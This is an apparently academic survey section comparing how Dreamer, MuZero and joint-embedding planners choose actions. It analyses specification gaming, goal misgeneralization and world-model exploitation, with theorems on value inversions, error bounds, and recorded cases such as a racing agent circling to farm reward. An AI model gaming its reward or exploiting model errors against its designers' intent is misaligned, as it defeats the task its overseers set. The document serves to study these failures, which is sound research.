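# Specification gaming in Dreamer and MuZero agents as evidence about latent world-model planners

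## How Dreamer, MuZero and joint-embedding planners choose actions

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from an action. An agent can use one to try out actions before taking them in the world. Dreamer and MuZero, both from Google DeepMind, combine a world model with reinforcement learning. They learn from a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action, and they also learn to predict that reward. Joint-embedding planners, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, receive no reward. A user gives them a picture of the desired outcome, and they search for actions whose predicted result is close to that picture, according to a distance formula that a person wrote in advance.

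Reinforcement learning agents sometimes earn their reward in ways that defeat its purpose. If agents that plan in learned models do this, planners with a fixed cost may do so too, depending on which parts of the two kinds of system correspond. The names of the parts are a poor guide to that, so this section follows a single decision through each design.

### One decision in DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third generation of the Dreamer agent. With the same settings throughout, the agent ran on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and searching for diamonds in the video game Minecraft. When a new Minecraft frame arrives, an encoder (a neural network) compresses it into a latent state, a vector far smaller than the image. A recurrent network keeps a running memory of earlier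 latent states and actions. The actor, a policy network, reads the memory and the latent state and outputs a probability for every available action. The agent samples one action from these probabilities and executes it, in the paper's words, "without lookahead planning".

The optimization happened earlier, during training. There the world model starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience and runs forward with no further images. At each imagined step the actor picks an action, the recurrent network updates its memory, and a dynamics predictor guesses the next latent state. A reward predictor outputs the reward that this state should bring, and another small network outputs whether the episode continues. The rollout stops at a horizon of 16 steps, where the critic, which is Dreamer's value function, estimates all the reward still to come. The imagined return at step t is

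R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}], with R_T = v_T at the last step,

where r_t is the predicted reward, c_t the continuation flag, v_t the critic's estimate, γ = 0.997 a discount on later rewards, and λ a weight that sets how far the return relies on the rollout and how far on the critic. Training makes an action more probable if its return beats the critic's estimate and less probable if it falls short, with a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

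The rewards and values in that formula are network outputs. The actor therefore optimizes against the reward predictor, the critic and the dynamics together, and it can learn to seek out errors in any of them that inflate the predicted return. Hafner and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem. With random initial weights, the reward predictor and critic could output large rewards at the start of training, which delayed learning, so they initialized the output weights of both to zero.

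DreamerV3 can also correct errors in its model, because the agent keeps acting while it trains and adds what it encounters to its stored experience. If the actor learns to pursue a reward that exists only in the model, the agent will try to collect it, receive nothing, and so generate data that trains the model to lower its prediction. This process doesn't help when the environment actually gives a reward for the wrong behavior.

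### One decision in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches when it acts. MuZero has three networks. A representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy prior, a learned guess at which actions are good.

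MuZero's training unrolls the model for five steps along real trajectories and fits three outputs. The predicted reward should match the observed reward. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game, or in Atari the rewards of the next several steps plus a later search's estimate of the rewards after that. The policy prior should match the action probabilities from the search. Nothing else constrains the hidden state, so it can omit anything that does not help predict reward, value or policy. DreamerV3, by contrast, has a decoder that must reconstruct the input image from the latent state.

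The search is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree in which every node is a hidden state and every branch an action, through repeated simulations of three stages:

1. Selection. Starting at the current state, move down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest value of Q(a) + prior(a) × c × √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average return found so far through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, N(a) is the number of earlier visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all actions at the node. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly with N.
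2. Expansion. On reaching a branch with no node behind it, call the dynamics network once to create the node and its reward, and the prediction network once for its value and policy prior.
3. Backup. Carry the rewards along the path, plus the value at its end, back up to the start, and update Q and the visit counts on the way.

The second term in the selection rule can outweigh the value estimate. Suppose a node has two actions and 49 visits. The first action has Q = 0.6, a prior of 0.3 and 39 visits, so its score is about 0.67. The second has a lower Q of 0.4, but its prior is 0.7 and it has only 10 visits, so its score is about 0.96 and the next simulation goes to it. The policy prior can therefore keep the search near familiar moves, or return it to them, even when the value estimates favour other moves.

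Schrittwieser and colleagues ran MuZero with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The agent then samples its action according to how often the search visited each option. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a perfect simulator of the rules, whereas MuZero is given the legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, and it relies on its networks having learned that such continuations offer no advantage.

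### One decision in a joint-embedding planner

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small example of the other family. Its encoder E has about 5 million parameters and its predictor P about 10 million. Both learn from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. The main training term is the squared error between the predicted embedding (latent state) of the next frame and the embedding the encoder gives it. With this term alone, the encoder and predictor could reduce the error to zero by mapping every image to the same vector, but the embeddings would then carry no information about the images. A second term prevents this failure, called collapse, by pushing the distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

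The task arrives only at run time, as an image. In Push-T, one of the test environments, the agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. Let o be the current image and g an image of the block where it should be. A plan a, which is a sequence of actions, has the cost

J(a) = ||P(E(o), a) − E(g)||²

The planner encodes the current observation, applies the predictor once for each step of the plan, and measures the squared distance between the final predicted vector and the encoding of the goal image. Intermediate states do not affect the score.

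Maes and colleagues minimize J with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows.

1. Draw 300 random plans, each five planner steps long, from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one.
2. Run the predictor through each plan and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest plans, the elites.
4. Replace the mean and variance of the Gaussian with those of the elites, and draw 300 new plans from it.

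The CEM loop runs up to 30 times on Push-T and up to 10 times in the other environments. A Push-T search that runs all 30 iterations scores 9,000 candidate plans. The planner uses the mean of the last distribution as its plan. A plan has five steps of five environment actions each, and the agent executes all 25 actions before it looks at a new image and plans again. Maes and colleagues note that CEM is not guaranteed to find the global optimum and works poorly with large action spaces.

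Two other joint-embedding planners train only a predictor on top of a pretrained encoder. DINO-WM, which Maes and colleagues use as a baseline, uses the image encoder DINOv2, and V-JEPA 2-AC uses a video encoder. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a predictor of about 300 million parameters, which its developers trained on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and then ran on real Franka arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Its planning objective sums absolute differences, whereas LeWorldModel's sums squared differences, and it executes only the first action of each plan before replanning. For pick-and-place tasks, a person supplies two intermediate goal images as well as the final one, and the system pursues the three in order for 4, 10 and 4 steps. The developers capped each sampled action at about 13 centimetres of movement, because larger actions were rare in the training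 data and the model's predictions for them were less reliable.

The following table sets out which parts training produces in each design and which parts a person wrote.

| Part | DreamerV3 | MuZero | LeWorldModel | V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | learned | learned | learned, jointly with the predictor | learned beforehand, then frozen |
| World model | learned | learned | learned | learned |
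| Reward predictor | learned | learned | none | none |
| Value function | learned | learned | none | none |
| Policy | learned (actor) | learned (policy prior) | none | none |
| Rule that scores a future | fixed: discounted sum of predicted rewards and values | fixed: discounted sum of predicted rewards and values | fixed: squared distance to goal embedding | fixed: distance to goal embedding |
| Search when acting | none | fixed: tree search | fixed: CEM | fixed: CEM |
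| Where the task comes from | environment's reward | environment's reward | goal image | goal image |

### A fixed rule over learned vectors

For both families, a person wrote the formula in the scoring-rule row, and training supplies the numbers that go into it. The discounted sum in Dreamer and MuZero is as fixed as the squared distance in joint-embedding planners. In J(a), the subtraction and squaring are fixed, but the two vectors being compared, P(E(o), a) and E(g), both come from trained networks. It is therefore misleading to say, as people do, that Dreamer and MuZero have a learned objective and joint-embedding planners have a fixed one.

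The same distance rule can favor different plans depending on how the encoder scales each number in the embedding. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, a block's position and the robot arm's position, and the goal is (0, 0). Plan A puts the arm where the goal image shows it but leaves the block 3 units short, ending at (3, 0), a squared distance of 9 from the goal. Plan B puts the block in place but leaves the arm 4 units away, ending at (0, 4), a squared distance of 16. The planner picks A, though the user cared about the block. If training had instead produced an encoder that halved the scale of the arm's position, Plan B would end at (0, 2), a squared distance of 4, and the planner would pick it. LeWorldModel's embeddings have 192 numbers, and nobody chose what each one represents or how much it affects the distance.

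Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, make the general point that the planner ranks futures by the geometry of the embedding, but no training objective requires that geometry to reflect how many steps remain to the goal. Plain distance is also symmetric, while the number of steps between two states often depends on the direction. Knocking over a tower of blocks takes one push and rebuilding it takes many moves, yet the distance between the two embeddings is the same either way.

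Hu, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that minimizing the distance between the predicted and goal embeddings is equivalent to maximizing the goal's likelihood under a Gaussian centred on the prediction, with a spread fixed by hand. That is reasonable if an action has one likely outcome. But if a ball may roll to the left or the right of a post, a predictor trained to minimize squared error will output an embedding between the two outcomes, and the planner will compare the goal with an embedding that corresponds to no possible future.

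The families do differ in how their learned numbers are supervised. A reward predictor learns from labels that somebody intended as a statement of the task, however badly they stated it, while the embedding learns from prediction alone. A joint-embedding planner therefore has no reward signal that a designer could get wrong and no reward predictor that could predict it wrongly in unfamiliar situations, but nothing in its training makes the embedding distance reflect what the user wants. Later sections report measurements of the gap between that distance and the user's goal.

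"Fixed cost" can mean a goal-distance cost, an intrinsic cost or a guardrail cost. A goal-distance cost, the J above, changes with every goal image and measures only how closely the predicted outcome matches that image. An intrinsic cost is a hand-written term that applies to every task, such as a penalty for a low battery or an overheating joint. A guardrail cost penalizes predicted entry into states that the designer rules out, such as a blade close to a person's hand. Yann LeCun, who proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) behind these planners, bases his case for their safety on hard-wired intrinsic and guardrail costs. The published costs of LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC contain only the goal distance. V-JEPA 2-AC's cap on movement resembles a guardrail, but it limits which actions the search may propose, regardless of where the arm ends up.

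A guardrail also needs the quantity it constrains as an input. A rule about a blade being close to a hand is easy to write as a formula if some variable holds the distance between them, but a learned embedding has no such labelled variable. Someone must either train another network to estimate the distance from the embedding or measure it with a separate sensor, which can't measure distances in the imagined futures that the planner searches.

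### What researchers have published and deployed by late 2026

Newer versions of all three designs exist, and some of them move a part from one side of the table to the other.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the latest numbered Dreamer. It keeps the learned reward predictor, value function and policy, but like LeWorldModel and unlike DreamerV3, it learns from a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the environment. The agent learns to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings that total 2,500 hours of human play, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated). Dreamer 4 therefore lacks the correction described above for DreamerV3. If the policy finds an imagined reward that the real game would not give, training does not expose the error. Hafner and colleagues limit how far the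 policy can drift by penalizing departures from a frozen copy that imitates the human players.

New work still builds on DreamerV3, which *Nature* published in April 2025, according to the references in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026). The agent in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (November 2026) uses DreamerV3's latent model and, like DreamerV3, acts in one forward pass. Embo (2026), a company formed around the approach with a team that includes people who worked on Dreamer, announced $110 million in seed funding on November 23. It is building a "robot brain" that would practise motor skills in imagined scenarios.

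*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites MuZero variants, which have their own names, that handle chance events, learn Atari games from limited data or use a different search rule. It also cites an application outside games, controlling bit rate in the video compression format VP9.

The joint-embedding family is developing fastest. In October 2026, *RoboJEPA* (2026) kept the frozen V-JEPA encoder and the goal-image cost but trained the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), also from October, uses the newer V-JEPA 2.1 as its baseline for planning with a robot arm. Slow planning is one obstacle to practical use. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts V-JEPA 2-AC's planning time at about 16 seconds per action. LeWorldModel produces a full plan in less than one second, but on simpler simulated tasks.

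Other groups are replacing one or another of the fixed parts. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train a single model both to predict embeddings and to propose actions, so the planner scores learned proposals instead of random ones. The learned proposals are in effect a policy prior. *La-JEPA* (2026) uses prediction in the V-JEPA 2.1 embedding space only during training and generates actions with a policy at run time, so it is closer to Dreamer than to V-JEPA 2-AC. Bai and Xiong train a cost on the order of steps in recorded trajectories and use it in place of the distance for navigation and reaching tasks. Hu and colleagues derive a cost from the predictor's own training objective. They write that the cost is hand-written in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far. This is true of the planners they cite (DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and a navigation model), but Bai and Xiong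 had already published their learned cost in July.

"Deployed" here mostly means used in laboratory robots and simulators. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta, where he had worked on these models, to build world models at a start-up, AMI. In September an AMI vice president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

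### Four failures and where the fault lies

An agent may do the wrong thing for different reasons, so evidence from Dreamer or MuZero applies to a joint-embedding planner only if the planner has the part that caused the failure.

In specification gaming, an agent scores well on the objective as written without producing the result its designer intended. This is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a reward. If a call centre pays its staff for each call closed, some of them will hang up on customers. The staff know what hanging up does and the tally of closed calls is accurate, so the fault lies in the written objective. That objective is the environment's reward function for Dreamer and MuZero, and the goal image and distance rule for a joint-embedding planner. If the goal image shows a table with no cup on it, sliding the cup behind a cereal box may match the image as closely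 as taking the cup to the kitchen.

In goal misgeneralization, the objective is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. For example, a delivery robot is rewarded for reaching the mailroom and trains in buildings where the mailroom is always next to the lift, so it earns the reward every time. In a new building where the mailroom is elsewhere, it still drives smoothly, but it goes to the lift and waits there because that is the goal it learned. The fault is in whichever learned part represents the goal: the actor, critic or reward predictor in Dreamer, and the policy prior, value function or predicted reward in MuZero. LeWorldModel has none of these parts. It receives each goal as an image, and the encoder is the only learned part that could distort that goal.

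The encoder is therefore a borderline case between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Suppose it does not encode the block's angle, so that a plan that leaves the block askew reaches zero cost. If the angle is also missing from its encodings of the training data, the planner's objective was wrong from the start, and the case is specification gaming. If it encodes the angle in training but not under new lighting, the failure has the form of goal misgeneralization, although no reward was involved.

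Model exploitation means choosing actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. For example, a route planner whose map shows a bridge that was never built will send a driver over it because the bridge makes the route look short. The objective of arriving soon is fine, and the fault lies in the map, which is the planner's world model. Even rare errors can do harm because a search picks the best-scoring plan out of thousands, and a plan can score well either because it works or because the model is mistaken in its favour. All three designs optimize actions against a learned model's predictions. DreamerV3's actor does so in training, MuZero does so both in training and when it acts, and LeWorldModel does so only when it acts, by which time its predictor no longer changes. Replanning gives LeWorldModel a true starting point every 25 actions, but the predictor will make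 the same mistake from there because replanning doesn't correct it.

Exploration failure, the most ordinary of the four, occurs when the agent's data lack the states or actions it would need, so neither its model nor its policy can make use of them. The cause is the behavior policy, meaning whatever chose the actions in the data. Dreamer and MuZero collect their own data, and both add some randomness to their choices to reduce this risk. LeWorldModel depends on recordings collected by others. For Two-Room, a simple navigation task, those came from a scripted walker that heads for the door and then for the target, with some noise added. Maes and colleagues accept recordings from any kind of behavior "as long as they sufficiently cover the environment dynamics", which is a demanding condition. An exploration failure can also lead to model exploitation, because the model's predictions are guesses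 where it has no data, and the search selects actions whose predicted outcomes are favorable. V-JEPA 2-AC caps movement to guard against this.

For a joint-embedding planner, one can often tell these cases apart afterward by encoding the image of the real outcome, comparing its cost with the cost the planner predicted, and checking whether the task succeeded. A low predicted cost with a high real one suggests a fault in the predictor, perhaps caused by its training data. If both costs are low and the block is still in the wrong place, the fault is in the objective, which includes the encoder. If every plan the search tried had a high predicted cost, either the search missed a good plan or the model wrongly gave one a high cost. One can similarly compare predicted and received reward in Dreamer and MuZero, but the reward function may itself be flawed, so a person still has to look at what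 the agent did.

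## What the theory proves about wrong rewards and wrong models

Specification gaming and model exploitation have different causes but the same mathematical form. In both, the agent calculates that the worse of two behaviors is the better one. Theorists have worked out when such reversals exist and how large they can get, and their results limit how far a correct cost function can protect a planner whose predictor is wrong.

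### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions in the same environment. The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy is what the agent optimizes. The value J of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the discounted reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

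J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π).

In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but is unhackable. It sometimes scores two options equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

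*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, keeps the reward fixed and varies the dynamics instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares a true transition model T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, with a learned one, T′. The two are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

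The paper calls either kind of reversal a value inversion. Both definitions require only that an inversion exist, even if an optimizer may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict for this reason. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change, so a dishwashing reward that ranks that solution too low does no harm.

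A model can also be inaccurate without ranking any policy above a better one. In one example from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the learned model mixes the true probabilities with 30% uniform noise. Its predictions are wrong throughout, but it still ranks all the policies in the comparison correctly.

### Why inversions are nearly unavoidable

With finitely many states and actions, a policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each action in each state. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to that one's. On any such set, two value functions have an inversion (a pair of policies they rank in opposite orders) unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

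The proof compares how a policy's value under T and its value under T′ respond to small changes in the policy. At any policy, each value has a direction of steepest increase. If these two directions differ even slightly, there is a third direction in which value rises under T and falls under T′. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies, the first better under T and the second better under T′.

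That leaves maps whose uphill directions agree throughout the open subset. J is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behavior in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. The two maps therefore rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the theorem for rewards, but their proof relies on value being linear in the reward. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so models needed the new proof, which covers both rewards and models.

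Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within a small margin of the best one contains an open subset. So does the set of all nearly deterministic policies. On a finite set of policies, apart from degenerate cases, Skalse and colleagues can always find a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no equivalent guarantee holds for models and treats this as bad news. But in its counterexample, every possible transition model ranks the three available policies in the same order. No wrong model can do any damage there, so the example is weak evidence that finite sets are dangerous.

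These theorems do not directly cover LeWorldModel, which has continuous states and actions and searches over action sequences. The map argument partly carries over, because its first step requires only that the real and predicted costs vary smoothly with the plan. Where they do, a predictor error that turns the gradient of the predicted cost slightly away from that of the real cost creates an inversion between neighboring plans. The inversion may be tiny, such as a preference for a plan that leaves the block very slightly farther from its target, and the size of inversions matters more to a planner than whether they exist.

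### Rewriting a wrong model as a wrong reward

Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward also reverses their ranking under the true dynamics.

The construction uses visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is then the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Suppose that π is truly better than π′ but the model reverses them. Run both policies in the true environment, record their visit counts, and define a new reward as the difference:

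R′(s, a) = F_π′(s, a) − F_π(s, a).

Under R′ and the true dynamics, the value of π′ minus the value of π is the sum of the squares of these differences in visit counts. The sum is positive because the policies earn different amounts of the original reward, so their visit counts must differ somewhere. π′ therefore has a higher value than π under R′, just as it did under the wrong model.

For example, a robot stands before two doors. The left door leads to a charging dock and the right door to a closet, and the robot stays wherever it ends up. It earns 1 point for each step in the dock, with a discount of 0.5. Going left is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and going right is worth 0. A model with the doors swapped also swaps these values, so the robot goes right. The policy "always left" has a visit count of 1 at the left door and 1 in the dock, and "always right" has 1 at the right door and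 1 in the closet. R′ is therefore +1 for the right door and the closet and −1 for the left door and the dock. With a perfect model and this reward, going right is worth 2 and going left is worth −2. An observer who saw only the robot walking into the closet could not tell whether its model or its reward was wrong.

The converse fails. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point whenever the agent takes action 1, and the proxy gives 1 point whenever it takes action 2. These rewards are hackable, since switching from action 1 to action 2 raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. No error in the dynamics could produce the same reversal, because neither reward depends on where the actions lead. A joint-embedding planner's cost depends entirely on the predicted outcome, so errors in its dynamics can produce such a reversal.

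A planner with a correct fixed cost function but wrong dynamics can therefore rank plans the same way a planner with a wrong cost function would. Writing the cost function by hand removes bad rankings caused by a wrong cost function, but not those caused by wrong dynamics.

The proposition does not show that a planner with a wrong model behaves as if it had a goal of its own. R′ is a table of numbers fitted to one pair of policies, and it need not rank any other pair the way the model does. In the door example, R′ amounts to "go to the closet" because the model's error was so simple. In a larger environment, it could be an arbitrary-looking pattern over thousands of states.

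If a planner scores only the final state, errors in its predictor can make it rank plans in a way that no wrong cost could. Suppose two plans bring the block to the same place, but the predictor is right about only one of them. The planner will prefer one plan to the other, whereas any cost defined on the real final state must score them equally. Model errors can therefore produce more erratic choices than a wrong objective, with no consistent preference behind them.

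### How much model error a long horizon allows

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance e to measure the size of an inversion. A model is e-exploitable if π is better than π′ by more than e in reality, but worse by more than e according to the model. The model's error d is a total variation distance, the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If an action succeeds 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the error for that state and action is 0.1.

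Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the effective horizon be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. A discount of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10. No inversion larger than e exists, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most

((1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)) / 2.

The derivation starts from a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. With an effective horizon h, the model's estimate of any single policy's value is off by at most

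B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d).

An inversion larger than e requires the errors on two policies to add up to more than 2e, so B must be larger than e. Setting B equal to e and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

When e = 1, the maximum reward per step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√d, so a model with d = 0.01 is safe up to an effective horizon of 11. A small example shows that this limit is exact. One state gives 1 point per step, and a second state is a trap that gives nothing forever. In reality, action 1 always stays in the first state and action 2 falls into the trap 1% of the time, but the model has the actions swapped. With an effective horizon of 11, staying is worth 11 points and risking the trap is worth 10. Action 1 is therefore 1 point better than action 2 in reality, but 1 point worse according to the model. At any longer horizon, the inversion exceeds 1 point.

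MuZero in Atari and DreamerV3 both use a discount of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. For e = 1, d would have to be about 0.000009, or roughly one part in 110,000. The requirement tightens so steeply because a longer horizon contains more steps at which an error can occur, and each error affects more reward afterward.

That figure assumes a very strict tolerance of one point out of a possible 333. Allowing inversions of a tenth of the maximum return raises the permitted d to about 0.0003. The formula also assumes that the agent computes all future reward by running its model. MuZero runs its model only within its search tree, and beyond that it relies on a value function whose training targets include real rewards. At long range, its measured model errors (reported in a later section) therefore matter less than the formula suggests.

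The bound also describes the worst case, and typical models can do much better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two examples from a random search for exploitable models with an effective horizon of 10. One model had d = 0.81 and a largest inversion of 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. The other had d = 0.64 and a largest inversion of 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.52. The less accurate model had the smaller inversion, so d alone is a poor guide to how badly a particular model will mislead a planner.

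### A bound for short plans with a final cost

A simpler bound applies to a joint-embedding planner, which scores only the final state of an H-step plan. Lobel and Parr show that if a model misplaces at most a fraction d of the probability at each step, the real and predicted distributions of states after H steps overlap by at least (1 − d)^H. They therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^H, which is never more than Hd.

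If the cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a plan's expected cost under the model differs from its real expected cost by at most Hd, because only the part of the two distributions that does not overlap contributes to the difference. If plan A is really better than plan B by more than e, but B is better than A by more than e under the model, the errors on the two plans add up to more than 2e. Neither error exceeds Hd, so e must be smaller than Hd, which means that no two-sided inversion after H steps exceeds Hd.

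If LeWorldModel's predictor had an error of d = 0.01, the limit on inversions for a five-step planner would be 5% of the cost range. An agent with an effective horizon of 333 would need d of about 0.00016 to keep inversions to the same share of the maximum return. The planner's advantage comes from its short horizon. The derivation doesn't require a hand-written cost, so a learned reward on the final state would satisfy the same bound.

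A planner that picks the plan its model scores highest can fall short of the best available plan by up to twice as much, 2Hd, if the model scores the chosen plan Hd too high and the best plan Hd too low. The bound covers only one round of planning. An agent that replans ten times to finish a task can incur a loss each time, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead may choose a dead end even if its predictions are perfect.

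### Why these bounds are empty for a deterministic predictor

Total variation measures how much probability is in the wrong place, but not how far it is from the right place. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it equals 1 whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close together they are. If a push moves a block 10 centimeters, d = 1 whether the model predicts 10.1 centimeters or 10 meters.

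LeWorldModel's predictor outputs a single vector, which will almost never match the true embedding exactly, so its d is 1 in practice, however accurate the predictor is. Both results still hold, but they rule nothing out, because the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + e, or two steps for e = 1, and the bound for short plans becomes H, which is at least as large as the whole cost range.

Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far one would have to move the probability on average to turn one distribution into the other. For the block it is 0.1 centimeters. To follow such an error through several steps, one needs a limit on how much each step can magnify it. A function has Lipschitz constant K if two inputs a distance x apart never produce outputs more than Kx apart. If the one-step error is at most Δ everywhere, the error after H steps is at most

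Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)),

where K is the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's. Over five steps this comes to 5Δ if K = 1 and 31Δ if K = 2. Over 20 steps it is 20Δ for K = 1 and more than a million Δ for K = 2.

This gives a usable limit on inversions for a joint-embedding planner. An error in a predicted embedding changes its distance to the goal embedding by at most the size of that error. By the same argument as before, no two-sided inversion in the distance can exceed the error bound above. LeWorldModel squares the distance, which changes the size of the gaps but not the ranking. For the squared distance, *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) derives a Lipschitz constant of four times the radius within which the embeddings lie.

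Δ is hard to establish because it must hold for every state and action that the search might consider, whereas training only reduces the average error on recorded data. Because a search tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates, as *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also notes, that average can be misleading. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) therefore measures prediction error separately on recorded actions and on actions the planner selected.

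K is easier to control because a designer can build the limit into the network. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, does this for a joint-embedding model by capping how much each layer can magnify its input. The cap was meant to make the model easier to optimize against, and Younger notes that the resulting planner enforces safety "in the learned model rather than in the environment". A smooth predictor can also be less accurate. Shifting a fingertip's path by two millimeters can determine whether it misses a block or pushes it away. A predictor that can't change its output so abruptly must be wrong near the boundary between those outcomes, so a smaller K there means a larger Δ.

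Even when K is known, the bound can be extremely loose. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reproduction of LeWorldModel magnifies small errors on Push-T. The largest magnification averaged 2.46 after one step and 21.51 after 20. If every step had magnified errors by 2.46 in the same direction, the total magnification after 20 steps would have been about 66 million. These measurements cover only sampled states, so they can't rule out worse behavior elsewhere.

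Zhang and colleagues then tried a predictor in which each action applies a fixed matrix and a fixed shift to the embedding. Its one-step errors were 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as those of the LeWorldModel reproduction, but they grew more slowly over repeated predictions. Average planning success across four tasks rose from 82.7% to 92.7%. Most of the gain appeared only when they also trained the new predictor on its own five-step predictions, so the simpler structure alone does not explain it. The result still fits the formula, in which a small Δ helps little if later steps magnify it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) similarly found that lower one-step error was associated with better planning at a short horizon but not at a long one.

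These results limit errors in the distance between embeddings. Conclusions about the block itself also require the encoder to preserve physical distances to within fixed factors, so that states far apart in the world never get nearly identical embeddings. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) assumes this property, because the training term that keeps LeWorldModel's embeddings from collapsing does not guarantee it. In a simple task, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that LeWorldModel's squared embedding distance followed physical distance only near the goal and stopped increasing farther away. Far from the goal, even a perfect predictor would give the planner little indication of which plans lead closer to the goal.

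## Reward failures recorded in Dreamer and MuZero agents

The public record contains few examples of Dreamer or MuZero agents preferring the worse of two behaviors because of a wrong reward or a wrong model, though this can happen in theory. The best-known list of specification gaming has no entry for either, and the main papers on DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 and MuZero describe no agent that earned its reward while defeating the purpose of the task. Most of the evidence comes from a 2018 predecessor of Dreamer, a small study of DreamerV3, and the precautions that developers took against failures they expected.

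### What the lists of incidents contain

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind compiled the best-known list of specification gaming examples. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, restricts the entries to behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has just over 60 entries, the newest from 2021. Only three involve a system that learned its environment's dynamics. The rest, including the famous ones, came from systems without a world model, such as model-free reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms.

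That copy predates DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, but not MuZero or the first Dreamer, which both date from 2019. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Krakovna, presents a newer collection of 26 cases. Its example of an agent exploiting a learned world model is the 2018 experiment described below. Its Minecraft case involves OpenAI's VPT, which has no world model.

The most famous case is a boat in the racing game Coast Runners, described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, and they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent drove in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. It had no world model, but one would not have helped, because an agent like DreamerV3 would learn to predict the reward for each block, and a more accurate model would only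 make it circle more reliably.

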